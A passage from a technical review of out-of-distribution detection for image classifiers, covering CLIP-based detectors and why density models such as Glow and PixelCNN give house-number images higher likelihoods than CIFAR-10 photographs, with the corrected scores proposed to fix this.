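### Detectors based on CLIP

CLIP is a network trained on pairs of images and captions to give matching images and text similar features. It can classify an image without further training by measuring how similar the image is to a written description of each class. The MCM detector applies a softmax to these similarities and uses the largest value as its score, much like MSP. GL-MCM also compares parts of the image with the descriptions, and GalLop learns better descriptions from a few training images.

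Krumpl and colleagues tried all three on the almond task. CLIP classified only 20% of the almond images correctly, and 35% after the researchers improved the descriptions. GalLop, with 16 training images, reached 78%, compared with nearly 96% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| GL-MCM | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
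| GalLop | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

These are AUROC values, and all those in the first two rows are worse than chance. MCM usually gave a photograph from ImageNet, or a plain coloured square, a higher score for belonging to the almond classes than it gave an actual almond. This is probably because CLIP could barely distinguish the seven almond products, so it spread its probability across them and gave real almonds low scores. GalLop had the highest AUROC of the three, but at the threshold that keeps 95% of the almonds, it accepted 90% of the near-OOD images.

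One task with one version of CLIP, a model from 2021, is weak evidence about vision-language models in general. But the failure is consistent with what Li and colleagues found with ImageNet-21k. Broad pretraining helps when the pretraining data include images similar to the test images, and pictures of almonds falling past a blue light are rare on the web.

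## Density models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, imagine a classifier that solves its task using a single pixel. It would be confident about any image in which that pixel had the expected value. A density model has to account for every pixel, so it seems better suited to detecting whether an image resembles the training data.

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to fit a density model to the training inputs and reject any input that gets a low density. Low density is supposed to mean that few training examples were nearby, so the classifier had little to learn from. The method needs no labels and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers usually trace it to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop on novelty detection. A panel at a workshop on Bayesian inference suggested it again at the end of 2017, and Nalisnick and colleagues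 then tested it on the strongest density models of the time.

### How a flow and an autoregressive model compute a likelihood

A normalizing flow is a network f that turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers and can run backwards to recover the image exactly. Training pushes these lists towards a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density has a simple formula. The density of the image follows from the change-of-variables rule:

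log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of the Gaussian at z. The second, the volume term, is the logarithm of the factor by which f stretches a small volume around x. For example, if the data are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the flow f(x) = 2x turns them into a standard Gaussian, which has a density of 0.40 at zero. Since f doubles every length, the density of x at zero is twice that, or 0.80. Without the factor of 2, the density of x would integrate to one half instead of 1.

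For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the matrix ∂f/∂x has 3,072 rows and columns, and its determinant is expensive to compute in general. Flows avoid the expense by using layers with simple determinants. An affine coupling layer splits the numbers into two halves, a and b. It copies b and replaces a with

a · exp(s(b)) + t(b)

where s and t are ordinary neural networks. To undo the layer, one computes s(b) and t(b) again from the copied half, subtracts t(b) and divides by exp(s(b)). The layer's volume term is just the sum of the outputs of s. Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018, stacks many such layers and mixes the channels between them with 1×1 convolutions, which multiply the values at each position by a small matrix.

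An autoregressive model puts the pixel values in order and predicts each one from those before it:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

PixelCNN predicts each pixel using convolutions that cover only earlier pixels. The version that Nalisnick and colleagues trained outputs a probability for each possible pixel value. If it gives the correct value a probability of 1/8 every time, the image scores 3 bits per dimension (BPD).

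### The result

Nalisnick and colleagues used a version of Glow small enough to train on one GPU. They trained it on CIFAR-10, where it nearly matched the original Glow's 3.35 BPD on test images, and then measured the likelihood it gave to the house numbers in SVHN. They also trained a Glow on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothes, and tested it on MNIST digits. The table gives the average BPD, where lower means more likely.

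| Training set | Its training images | Its test images | Unseen dataset | Constant image | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned house numbers a much higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images, by an average of 1.075 bits per dimension (BPD). Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, a likelihood ratio with nearly a thousand digits. The gap between CIFAR-10 training and test images is only about 240 bits. For a model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the gap is 1.125 BPD, or 882 bits over 784 pixels. In both cases, the whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for the dataset the model was not trained on, so a few unusual images don't explain the averages.

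The last two columns show that the model gives random pixels an extremely low likelihood, whereas the classifiers that Hein and colleagues tested were highly confident about noise. But the model gives a blank grey square a higher likelihood than it gives any of the photographic datasets, so a test that rejects low-likelihood inputs would accept the square.

A Glow model trained on SVHN scored 2.057 BPD on SVHN test images. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers worse than a model trained on them, by about 1,020 bits per image. But house numbers are so easy to predict that the CIFAR-10 model still assigns them higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. For this reason, some later detectors compare two models on the same image.

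### Changing the model, the data and the training

Besides Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues saw the effect in RealNVP, an earlier flow, in PixelCNN, and in a variational autoencoder, which gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. PixelCNN is the most informative of these because it assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, so the way a density depends on the choice of coordinates cannot explain the effect in that model.

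Other training datasets gave similar results. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to faces. One trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, although the difference was large only for SVHN.

The effect disappeared in the reverse direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gave pictures of clothes lower likelihoods than handwritten digits. Anyone who tested only these pairs would have concluded that Bishop's method works.

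Nalisnick and colleagues also checked whether overfitting explained the result. House numbers had higher likelihoods at every point they measured during training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

The volume term seemed a more likely cause. When the researchers split the likelihood into its two terms, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term was higher by more than that difference. There was also a theoretical reason to suspect the volume term, because it rewards a flow for having large derivatives, and so for reacting strongly to small changes in the pixels, which many other training methods penalise. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, later measured how far the volume term determines a Glow's ranking of CIFAR-10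 images. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by total likelihood had a correlation of 0.9975 with the ranking by the volume term, and only 0.588 with the ranking by the Gaussian term.

Nalisnick and colleagues removed the volume term's influence by training a Glow whose coupling layers only add t(b) and never rescale. In this constant-volume flow, the volume term depends only on the weights of the 1×1 convolutions, so it is the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood, which is possible only if house numbers end up closer to the centre of the Gaussian than photographs do. Although the volume term produces the effect in an ordinary Glow, the effect can also occur when that term is the same for every image.

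### The second-order analysis

Constant-volume flows are simple enough for some theory. Nalisnick and colleagues asked when an unfamiliar dataset q will have a higher average log-likelihood than the training distribution p. They replaced the model's log-likelihood with its second-order Taylor expansion around a point x₀, which uses only the slope and curvature at that point. If both datasets have their mean at x₀, the slope terms vanish, leaving

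average over q − average over p ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_q − Σ_p)}

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at x₀, Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood.

A one-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which fits its training data perfectly, and the unfamiliar data have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Then H is −1, and the average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar data is higher by ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375 nats, or 0.54 bits. With 3,072 independent values of this kind, the difference would be about 1,660 bits per image.

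For a constant-volume Glow whose Gaussian has variance σ², the estimate becomes

(1 / 2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

Each α depends on the convolution weights for one colour channel. The three numbers are how much the pixel variances of CIFAR-10 exceed those of SVHN in each channel, summed over all positions in the image. In the first channel, the totals are 61.9 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6 for SVHN. Because all three numbers are positive and each α is squared, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the weights are. This would explain why more training and averaging over five models made no difference. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

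Predictions from the analysis also proved correct. Of the colour datasets compared, ImageNet has the largest pixel variance and SVHN the smallest, and their likelihoods under the ImageNet model follow the predicted order. Moving pixel values closer to mid-grey, which reduces an image's variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

However, the formula rests on several rough assumptions. It treats the two datasets as having about the same mean, but their means differ by up to almost 38 of the 256 brightness levels at some positions. The expansion approximates a complicated function by its shape around one average image. The derivation also treats pixels as uncorrelated and leaves out how the learned shifts t(b) vary with the image. The claim that the result holds for any weights therefore applies only to the approximation. The formula also covers only constant-volume flows,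 not the ordinary Glow or the PixelCNN in which the researchers first saw the effect.

Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation by adding faint Gaussian noise to the house numbers. The noise raised the pixel variance of SVHN from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. That increase corresponds to a noise standard deviation of about 1.6 brightness levels, which is hard to see. Yet the noise pushed the likelihoods of the house numbers below those of CIFAR-10 under an ordinary Glow. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, found a similar effect with Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. As they increased the noise on SVHN, the AUROC rose from very low values to almost 1 at a standard deviation of about 0.01.

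These results rule out per-pixel variance as the explanation for an ordinary Glow. An explanation that included the correlations between pixels might still hold. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 0.05, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.01. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 raises each pixel's variance by less than 0.1%, but it nearly doubles the variance of the difference. A model that has learned how smooth images are would be sensitive to this change, but the formula of Nalisnick and colleagues does not capture it because it leaves out the covariances.

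### Replications

Choi and colleagues found the effect independently in 2018. They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood to flag unfamiliar images. The AUROC on SVHN was 0.075, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It was 0.938 on shrunken ImageNet photographs, which are more varied than those in CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down it was 0.506, so likelihood barely distinguished them from upright ones.

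The effect was weaker in their variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST, which had an AUROC of 0.423 on MNIST. They also trained five Glows, the type of model Nalisnick and colleagues had used, and scored each image by the average of the five log-likelihoods minus their variance. All five models assigned high likelihoods to house numbers, but the values differed between models, so subtracting the variance raised the AUROC on SVHN to 1.00.

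Choi and colleagues infer from the high likelihoods that Glow maps house numbers closer to the centre of its Gaussian than it maps training images. This inference is valid for a constant-volume flow, but in an ordinary Glow the volume term alone can raise the likelihood, as it did in the model that Nalisnick and colleagues analysed.

Six years later, *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with newly trained flows and diffusion models. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and one can compute its likelihood by treating it as a continuous flow. The table gives the AUROC of likelihood for each pair. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

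| Training set | OOD set | Flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 |

Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 do as badly as flows at detecting house numbers (SVHN), but those trained on SVHN still detect CIFAR-10 images. Rejecting images with high likelihood instead of low would not help, because the flow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN would rise to 0.937 but its AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 would fall to 0.013. The Omniglot row also shows that the type of model can matter a great deal for a particular pair of datasets.

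The CelebA figure should be read with some caution, since Choi and colleagues had obtained 0.756 with a flow on the same two datasets. Differences in how researchers crop and resize the faces may be part of the reason. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites an earlier diffusion-based detector by Heng and colleagues, which had an AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA of 0.999 with the smaller images enlarged and 0.502 with the larger ones shrunk. Enlarging images blurs them, which makes them easy to detect.

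Kamkari and colleagues also computed likelihoods for images that the models had generated themselves. A flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own generated clothes clearly lower likelihoods than MNIST digits, and they found similar results for colour images and for diffusion models. A poor fit to the training data can't explain these results, because a model's own samples come from exactly the distribution it has learned, and they still score below images that it practically never generates.

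### The effect in 2026

Bomatter and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 results as widely replicated and treat the unreliability of likelihood as settled. Their detector runs a continuous flow backwards and tests whether the resulting numbers look like Gaussian noise. Kim and Yoon keep the likelihood but first add noise to each image, with more noise for images that a pretrained network finds less similar to the training set. Their method worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, so detection evidently depends on the pretrained network.

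*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in speech synthesis, where a flow can assign high likelihoods to mispronounced sounds. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) cites the problem as a reason not to rely on a single likelihood in probabilistic circuits, which build a large distribution from sums and products of small ones.

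Tabular data seem to be mostly free of this problem, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why. Choi and colleagues had already obtained an AUROC of 0.946 for detecting fraudulent card payments with a single variational autoencoder trained only on normal payments.

In recent experiments using only the CIFAR-10 test images, Lu and colleagues ranked the images by likelihood under different models and found that the rankings largely agree. The rank correlation between PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet was 0.89. Smooth, plain pictures ranked highest and cluttered ones lowest, and the PixelCNN++ ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by JPEG file size, smallest first.

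They then retrained Glow on only the tenth of the training images with the lowest likelihood, which are the most cluttered. The new ranking of the test images was almost identical to the old one. Even when Glow was trained on a single cluttered image, its ranking had a correlation of at least 0.84 with the original, so it gave higher likelihoods to plain pictures of a kind it had not been trained on. These results contradict the assumption behind Bishop's method that density is high where training examples are plentiful.

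Part of this preference is built into Glow's design, since even an untrained Glow had a correlation of 0.48 with the trained one. An untrained PixelCNN++ had almost no correlation with its trained version. PixelCNN++ was also the exception in the single-image experiment, where its correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.13. It seemed to assign higher likelihoods to pictures with colours and textures like those of the one image it was trained on.

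## Why high density does not mean familiar

Density models give simple images high likelihoods even when their training images were cluttered. Researchers have traced this to the low entropy of simple data, to local pixel statistics, to the geometry of high-dimensional distributions and to the small number of directions in which simple images vary. Each explanation has a corresponding corrected score. These scores fix many of the well-known failures, but several make detection worse where the uncorrected likelihood already worked.

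### Entropy and complexity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. Suppose a model with density p scores data from another distribution q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model fits these data:

KL(q‖p) = average over q of [log q(x) − log p(x)]

It is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. The average of −log q(x) is the entropy H(q), so rearranging gives

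average over q of log p(x) = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

A dataset can therefore have a high average likelihood because the model fits it well, or just because its entropy is low.

In the 2018 experiment with Glow, house numbers took about 7,340 bits per image under the model trained on CIFAR-10. This figure is the sum of the house numbers' entropy and their divergence from the model. A Glow trained on house numbers took about 6,320 bits, so the entropy is at most about 6,320 bits and the divergence is at least 1,020. CIFAR-10 test images took 10,640 bits under the CIFAR-10 model, so the divergence would have to exceed 4,300 bits for house numbers to be less likely on average.

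The two datasets' likelihoods could overlap a lot even if their averages differ, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound the share of pairs in which the OOD image has the higher likelihood. If its log-likelihood is higher by μ on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of σ, that share is at least 1 − σ²/μ². With an average gap of 3,300 bits and a standard deviation of, say, 1,000 bits, the share is at least 91%, and the AUROC of likelihood is at most 0.09.

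This explanation is limited because the identity holds for every model and dataset, so no experiment could contradict it. It shows that low entropy can outweigh a poor fit, but doesn't explain why the CIFAR-10 model fits house numbers as well as it does. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also concede that if familiar and unfamiliar images never overlapped, a perfect model would give the unfamiliar ones zero density, and the divergence would be infinite. They accept that imperfect fit may be part of the problem, because real models behave differently.

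Entropy is a property of a whole distribution, so a detector that scores single images needs another measure of complexity. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, use the size of the image file after lossless compression. They first tested how strongly complexity affects likelihood by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks, enlarging the result to the original size each time, until the image was a single flat colour. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the images a higher likelihood at each step. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. A detector that used only compressed size would therefore perform about the same as one that used the model's likelihood.

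Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the model's negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension (BPD):

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S marks an image as unfamiliar because the model predicts it poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. A compressor that encodes an image in L bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^−L, so S is also the log-likelihood ratio between the compressor, treated as a universal model, and the trained model.

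*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) reports averages that show the effect. The paper's PixelCNN averaged 3.12 BPD on CIFAR-10 and 2.13 on house numbers, while the FLIF compressor averaged 4.19 and 2.93. The average S is therefore −1.07 for CIFAR-10 and −0.80 for house numbers, which puts the two datasets in the right order.

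The table gives AUROC values from Serrà and colleagues for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

| OOD set | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
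| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

These figures compare each set with CIFAR-10's training images. The last row shows that Glow scores even new CIFAR-10 photographs as somewhat unfamiliar by this measure, so its 0.716 for ImageNet photographs is less good than it seems.

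The result for faces did not hold up well in later tests. Kim and Yoon obtained 0.625 with a compression-based score and a different flow, and Kamkari and colleagues obtained 0.479. The averages from Zhang and colleagues also count against the result, because they give an S of −1.11 for their shrunken faces, which rates the faces as slightly more familiar than CIFAR-10 itself.

The compression-based score also has a drawback when the unfamiliar images are the more complex ones, because it discounts the complexity that distinguishes them. Kim and Yoon trained a flow on MNIST digits and used pictures of clothes as OOD images. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.979, and the compression-based score had 0.341.

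### Adding entropy instead of subtracting it

Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), adds noise to an image before scoring it. The noise has a standard deviation of (1 − λ)α, where α is a constant and λ is the image's similarity to the training data. To get λ, they extract the image's features with a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and take the largest cosine similarity to the features of any training image, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way. With α = 0.4 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.02, or about 5 of 256 brightness levels, for an image with λ = 0.95 and about 31 levels for one with λ = 0.7.

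The entropy identity explains why this must work once the noise is strong enough. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s brightness levels has an entropy of ½ log₂(17.1 s²) bits per pixel value. Images with this noise added independently have at least that much entropy, and no model can average fewer bits than the entropy of the data it scores. At s = 2.67, or 0.0104 on the scale from 0 to 1, this minimum reaches 3.464 BPD, the average for CIFAR-10 test images under the 2018 Glow. Any images with more noise than that must have a lower average likelihood than those test images, whatever they show. This fits Kim and Yoon's experiment, which made house numbers detectable with noise of about 0.01.

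With CIFAR-10 as the training set, SPEM raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.026 to 0.992, and on faces from 0.635 to 0.983. It also stayed accurate on dataset pairs where plain likelihood already worked.

Using λ without the flow worked as well as SPEM or better on nine of ten dataset pairs. So did a version of SPEM in which the flow scored only the noise. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and do not claim to beat λ. They argue that the flow helps when similarity is a weaker signal. To test this, they drew λ at random so that it separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only 0.76, and SPEM then reached 0.78 to 0.82. But all three tests used house numbers as the training images, and the flow's likelihood on the unaltered images had an AUROC of at least 0.995, so combining the two signals gave a much worse detector than the flow alone.

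A second experiment, with 15 kinds of damage to MNIST digits, is more favourable to SPEM. SPEM matched or beat λ on damage that changed the images' entropy, though λ was better on geometric changes such as shifts. The method's success on ordinary photographs is still mostly evidence for pretrained features, and only weak evidence about density models.

### Local pixel statistics

Entropy doesn't explain why a model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 assigns such high density to images of house numbers. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) looked for the cause inside the flow. According to Kamkari and colleagues' summary, they found that the flow's convolutional layers mainly capture fine local detail and the relations between neighbouring pixels. These relations are similar in most images, so what a flow learns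 about them from CIFAR-10 also applies to house numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues changed how the coupling layers divide up the pixels, and also trained flows on features from an image network instead of raw pixels.

Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion and corrected for it with a second model, trained on 80 million small images from the web. The two models have mostly local detail in common, and subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cancels it. With Glow and CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.939 on house numbers. The method requires a large extra dataset that resembles the images the detector will be used on.

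*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren et al., 2019) avoids the extra data by training the reference model, called the "background" model, on altered copies of the training images. Pixels are changed at random, which destroys the shapes but leaves much of the background. The score is log p(x) − log p_background(x).

Suppose that a model of clothes and a background model each use 0.1 bits to encode a black pixel. A handwritten digit has 634 black pixels and 150 pen pixels. The model of clothes needs 8 bits for each pen pixel, so it encodes the digit in 1,263 bits. A picture of a shirt has 384 black pixels and 400 shirt pixels that need 5 bits each, for a total of 2,038 bits. Likelihood under the model of clothes therefore ranks the digit as more familiar than the shirt. If the background model uses 8 bits for every pixel that isn't black, it encodes the digit in 1,263 bits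 and the shirt in 3,238. The log-likelihood ratio between the two models is then 0 bits for the digit and 1,200 bits for the shirt, so the ratio ranks the shirt as more familiar.

Serrà and colleagues point out that this requires both models to capture the background equally well. It also requires tuning the amount of random change and the strength of a penalty on the background model's weights. Zhang and colleagues object that many images don't divide into a background and a subject. Ratios of this kind work poorly with variational autoencoders, for which Xiao and colleagues devised a separate score called likelihood regret.

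Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use their identity to explain why such ratios succeed. For a reference model r,

average over q of [log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

The entropy of q cancels, but the ratio can still fail. The result depends on whether the unfamiliar data are closer to the reference model or to the main one, and data far from both could be closer to either. A flow trained on house numbers fits photographs badly, but a model of scrambled house numbers may fit them even worse.

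Kamkari and colleagues tested both kinds of correction on the same flows. The table gives the AUROC values.

| Training set | OOD set | Likelihood | Compression-corrected | Ren's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 |
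| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 |

In the last three rows, likelihood alone gives almost perfect detection, and both corrections make the results worse. Kamkari and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because they left out the pairs that likelihood handles well. On the other pairs, the ratio's results are also far below the published 0.997 on MNIST and 0.912 on house numbers. Ren and colleagues applied the method to PixelCNNs, so the kind of model may explain some of the difference.

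Zhang and colleagues tested the local explanation directly by building a model that sees only nearby pixels. Their local PixelCNN predicts each pixel from 24 neighbours, namely the three to its left and the seven nearest in each of the three rows above. Its samples have plausible textures but show no recognisable objects. They compared it with a full PixelCNN, which can use all earlier pixels, after training both on CIFAR-10. The full model was better on new CIFAR-10 images, at 3.12 BPD compared with 3.25 for the local model. On house numbers both scored 2.13, and on faces the full model scored 3.33 and the local model 3.35.

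Modeling long-range structure therefore saves about 400 bits per image on familiar photographs and almost none on unfamiliar ones, while the local part makes up nearly all of the likelihood for both. This comparison is the best evidence for the local explanation because it measures how much each part contributes. The difference log p_full(x) − log p_local(x) can also serve as a score, since it keeps only what the full model learned about larger structures. The score's AUROC was 0.969 on house numbers and 0.949 on faces. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was 1.000 on both MNIST and Omniglot.

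The size of the neighbourhood matters because, as it grows, the local model approaches the full one and the difference between them vanishes. Plain likelihood does badly or only moderately well on all four pairs. The local model is another reference model r, so the score may have the same trouble as Ren's ratio on images more complex than the training data.

### Typical sets

Another explanation is that samples from a high-dimensional distribution, whether of images or other data, may almost never come from the region where the density is highest.

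A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour image, has its highest density at the origin. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squares, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so it averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 78. Samples therefore lie about 55.4 from the origin, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The density at that distance is lower than at the origin by a factor of e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷.

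Samples end up near radius 55.4, despite the lower density, because there is much more volume there. Doubling the radius from 27.7 to 55.4 multiplies the volume of a thin shell of fixed thickness by 2³⁰⁷¹, while the density falls by a factor of only 2¹⁶⁶². If mid-grey is the mean, the plain grey image has the highest density under this model, but virtually no sample will look like it.

The typical set is the region where the negative log-density is close to its average, the entropy. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turn this definition into a test. For a batch of M images, they compute

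|average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training images|

and flag the batch if the result is too large. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw random batches of the same size from held-out familiar images and take the value that 99% of them stay below. An unusually high likelihood now counts against a batch as much as an unusually low one.

The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test flagged with Glow as the model. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces. The test wrongly flagged 1% or 2% of familiar batches.

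| Training set | OOD set | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging reduces the random variation between images. If log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 2,000 bits, a gap of 3,300 bits is 1.7 standard deviations for one image but 5.2 for an average of ten. A factory might be able to wait for ten images from the same faulty camera, but a clinic with one odd scan can't. Even batches of two mostly went undetected.

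For some datasets, the test fails at every batch size. A Glow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same likelihoods as faces, and the photographs' average was closer to the training average than the new faces' average was. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST had the same problem with NotMNIST, and the test flagged only 1% of batches at every size in the table. By the entropy identity, the test checks only the sum of a dataset's entropy and its divergence from the model. A dataset with 7,640 bits of entropy and a divergence of 3,000 bits would have the same average log-likelihood as CIFAR-10 under the 2018 Glow, so it would count as typical.

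The entropy-based test can rate a single unfamiliar image as more typical than the training images. Kim and Yoon applied the test to one image at a time, using a flow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.887 on house numbers but 0.363 on faces, probably because the likelihoods of faces cluster more tightly around the training average than those of the training images do.

Nalisnick and colleagues also measured typicality in the flow's Gaussian coordinates, by how far an image lies from the sphere of radius √3072. With Glow, this test flagged none of the MNIST batches. Li and colleagues object that different definitions of "typical" give very different detectors, and that the theory does not determine which to use.

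Choi and colleagues considered typicality in 2018 but preferred their ensemble score, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which subtracts the variance of the models' log-likelihoods from their average. For whole images, the variance can easily dominate. The gap of 3,300 bits between house numbers and CIFAR-10 is about 2,290 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. If the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers, only about 1% of their log-likelihood, would cancel the gap. WAIC therefore depends heavily on how much separately trained models happen to differ. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its reported performance and found no rigorous argument that it measures whether an image came from the model's distribution.

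### Data with few dimensions

In high dimensions, a standard Gaussian has one density peak, surrounded by one shell that contains most of the probability. Kamkari and colleagues describe another way a region can have high density but little probability, which fits images better. Photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel arrays. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of an image is the number of directions in which it can change and still be a plausible image of the same sort. A picture of a plain digit has fewer such directions than a picture of a shirt.

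The example is a mixture of two clouds of points in three dimensions, far apart. The main cloud, which stands for familiar data, has a standard deviation of σ = 1 in two directions and ε = 0.0001 in the third, so it resembles a sheet of paper. The rare cloud has a standard deviation of σ in one direction and ε in the other two, so it resembles a thread. The mixture weights are 0.999 for the sheet and 0.001 for the thread.

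The peak density of a Gaussian in three dimensions is 0.0635 divided by the product of its three standard deviations:

sheet: 0.999 × 0.0635 / (1 × 1 × 0.0001) ≈ 634

thread: 0.001 × 0.0635 / (0.0001 × 1 × 0.0001) ≈ 6,350

The thread has ten times the density of the sheet, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Probability is roughly density times volume, and the thread's volume is smaller by a factor of 10,000. In general, the thread has the higher density whenever ε is less than σ times the thread's weight. A thin enough thread would have the higher density even if its weight were one in a billion.

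This explains why the effect runs in only one direction. If the unfamiliar data had more dimensions than the familiar data, a high density over them would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate such images. It never does, so a model can give high density only to unfamiliar data with few dimensions. The example doesn't explain why the thread lies where the house numbers are. For that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the local-statistics explanation of Kirichenko and Schirrmeister.

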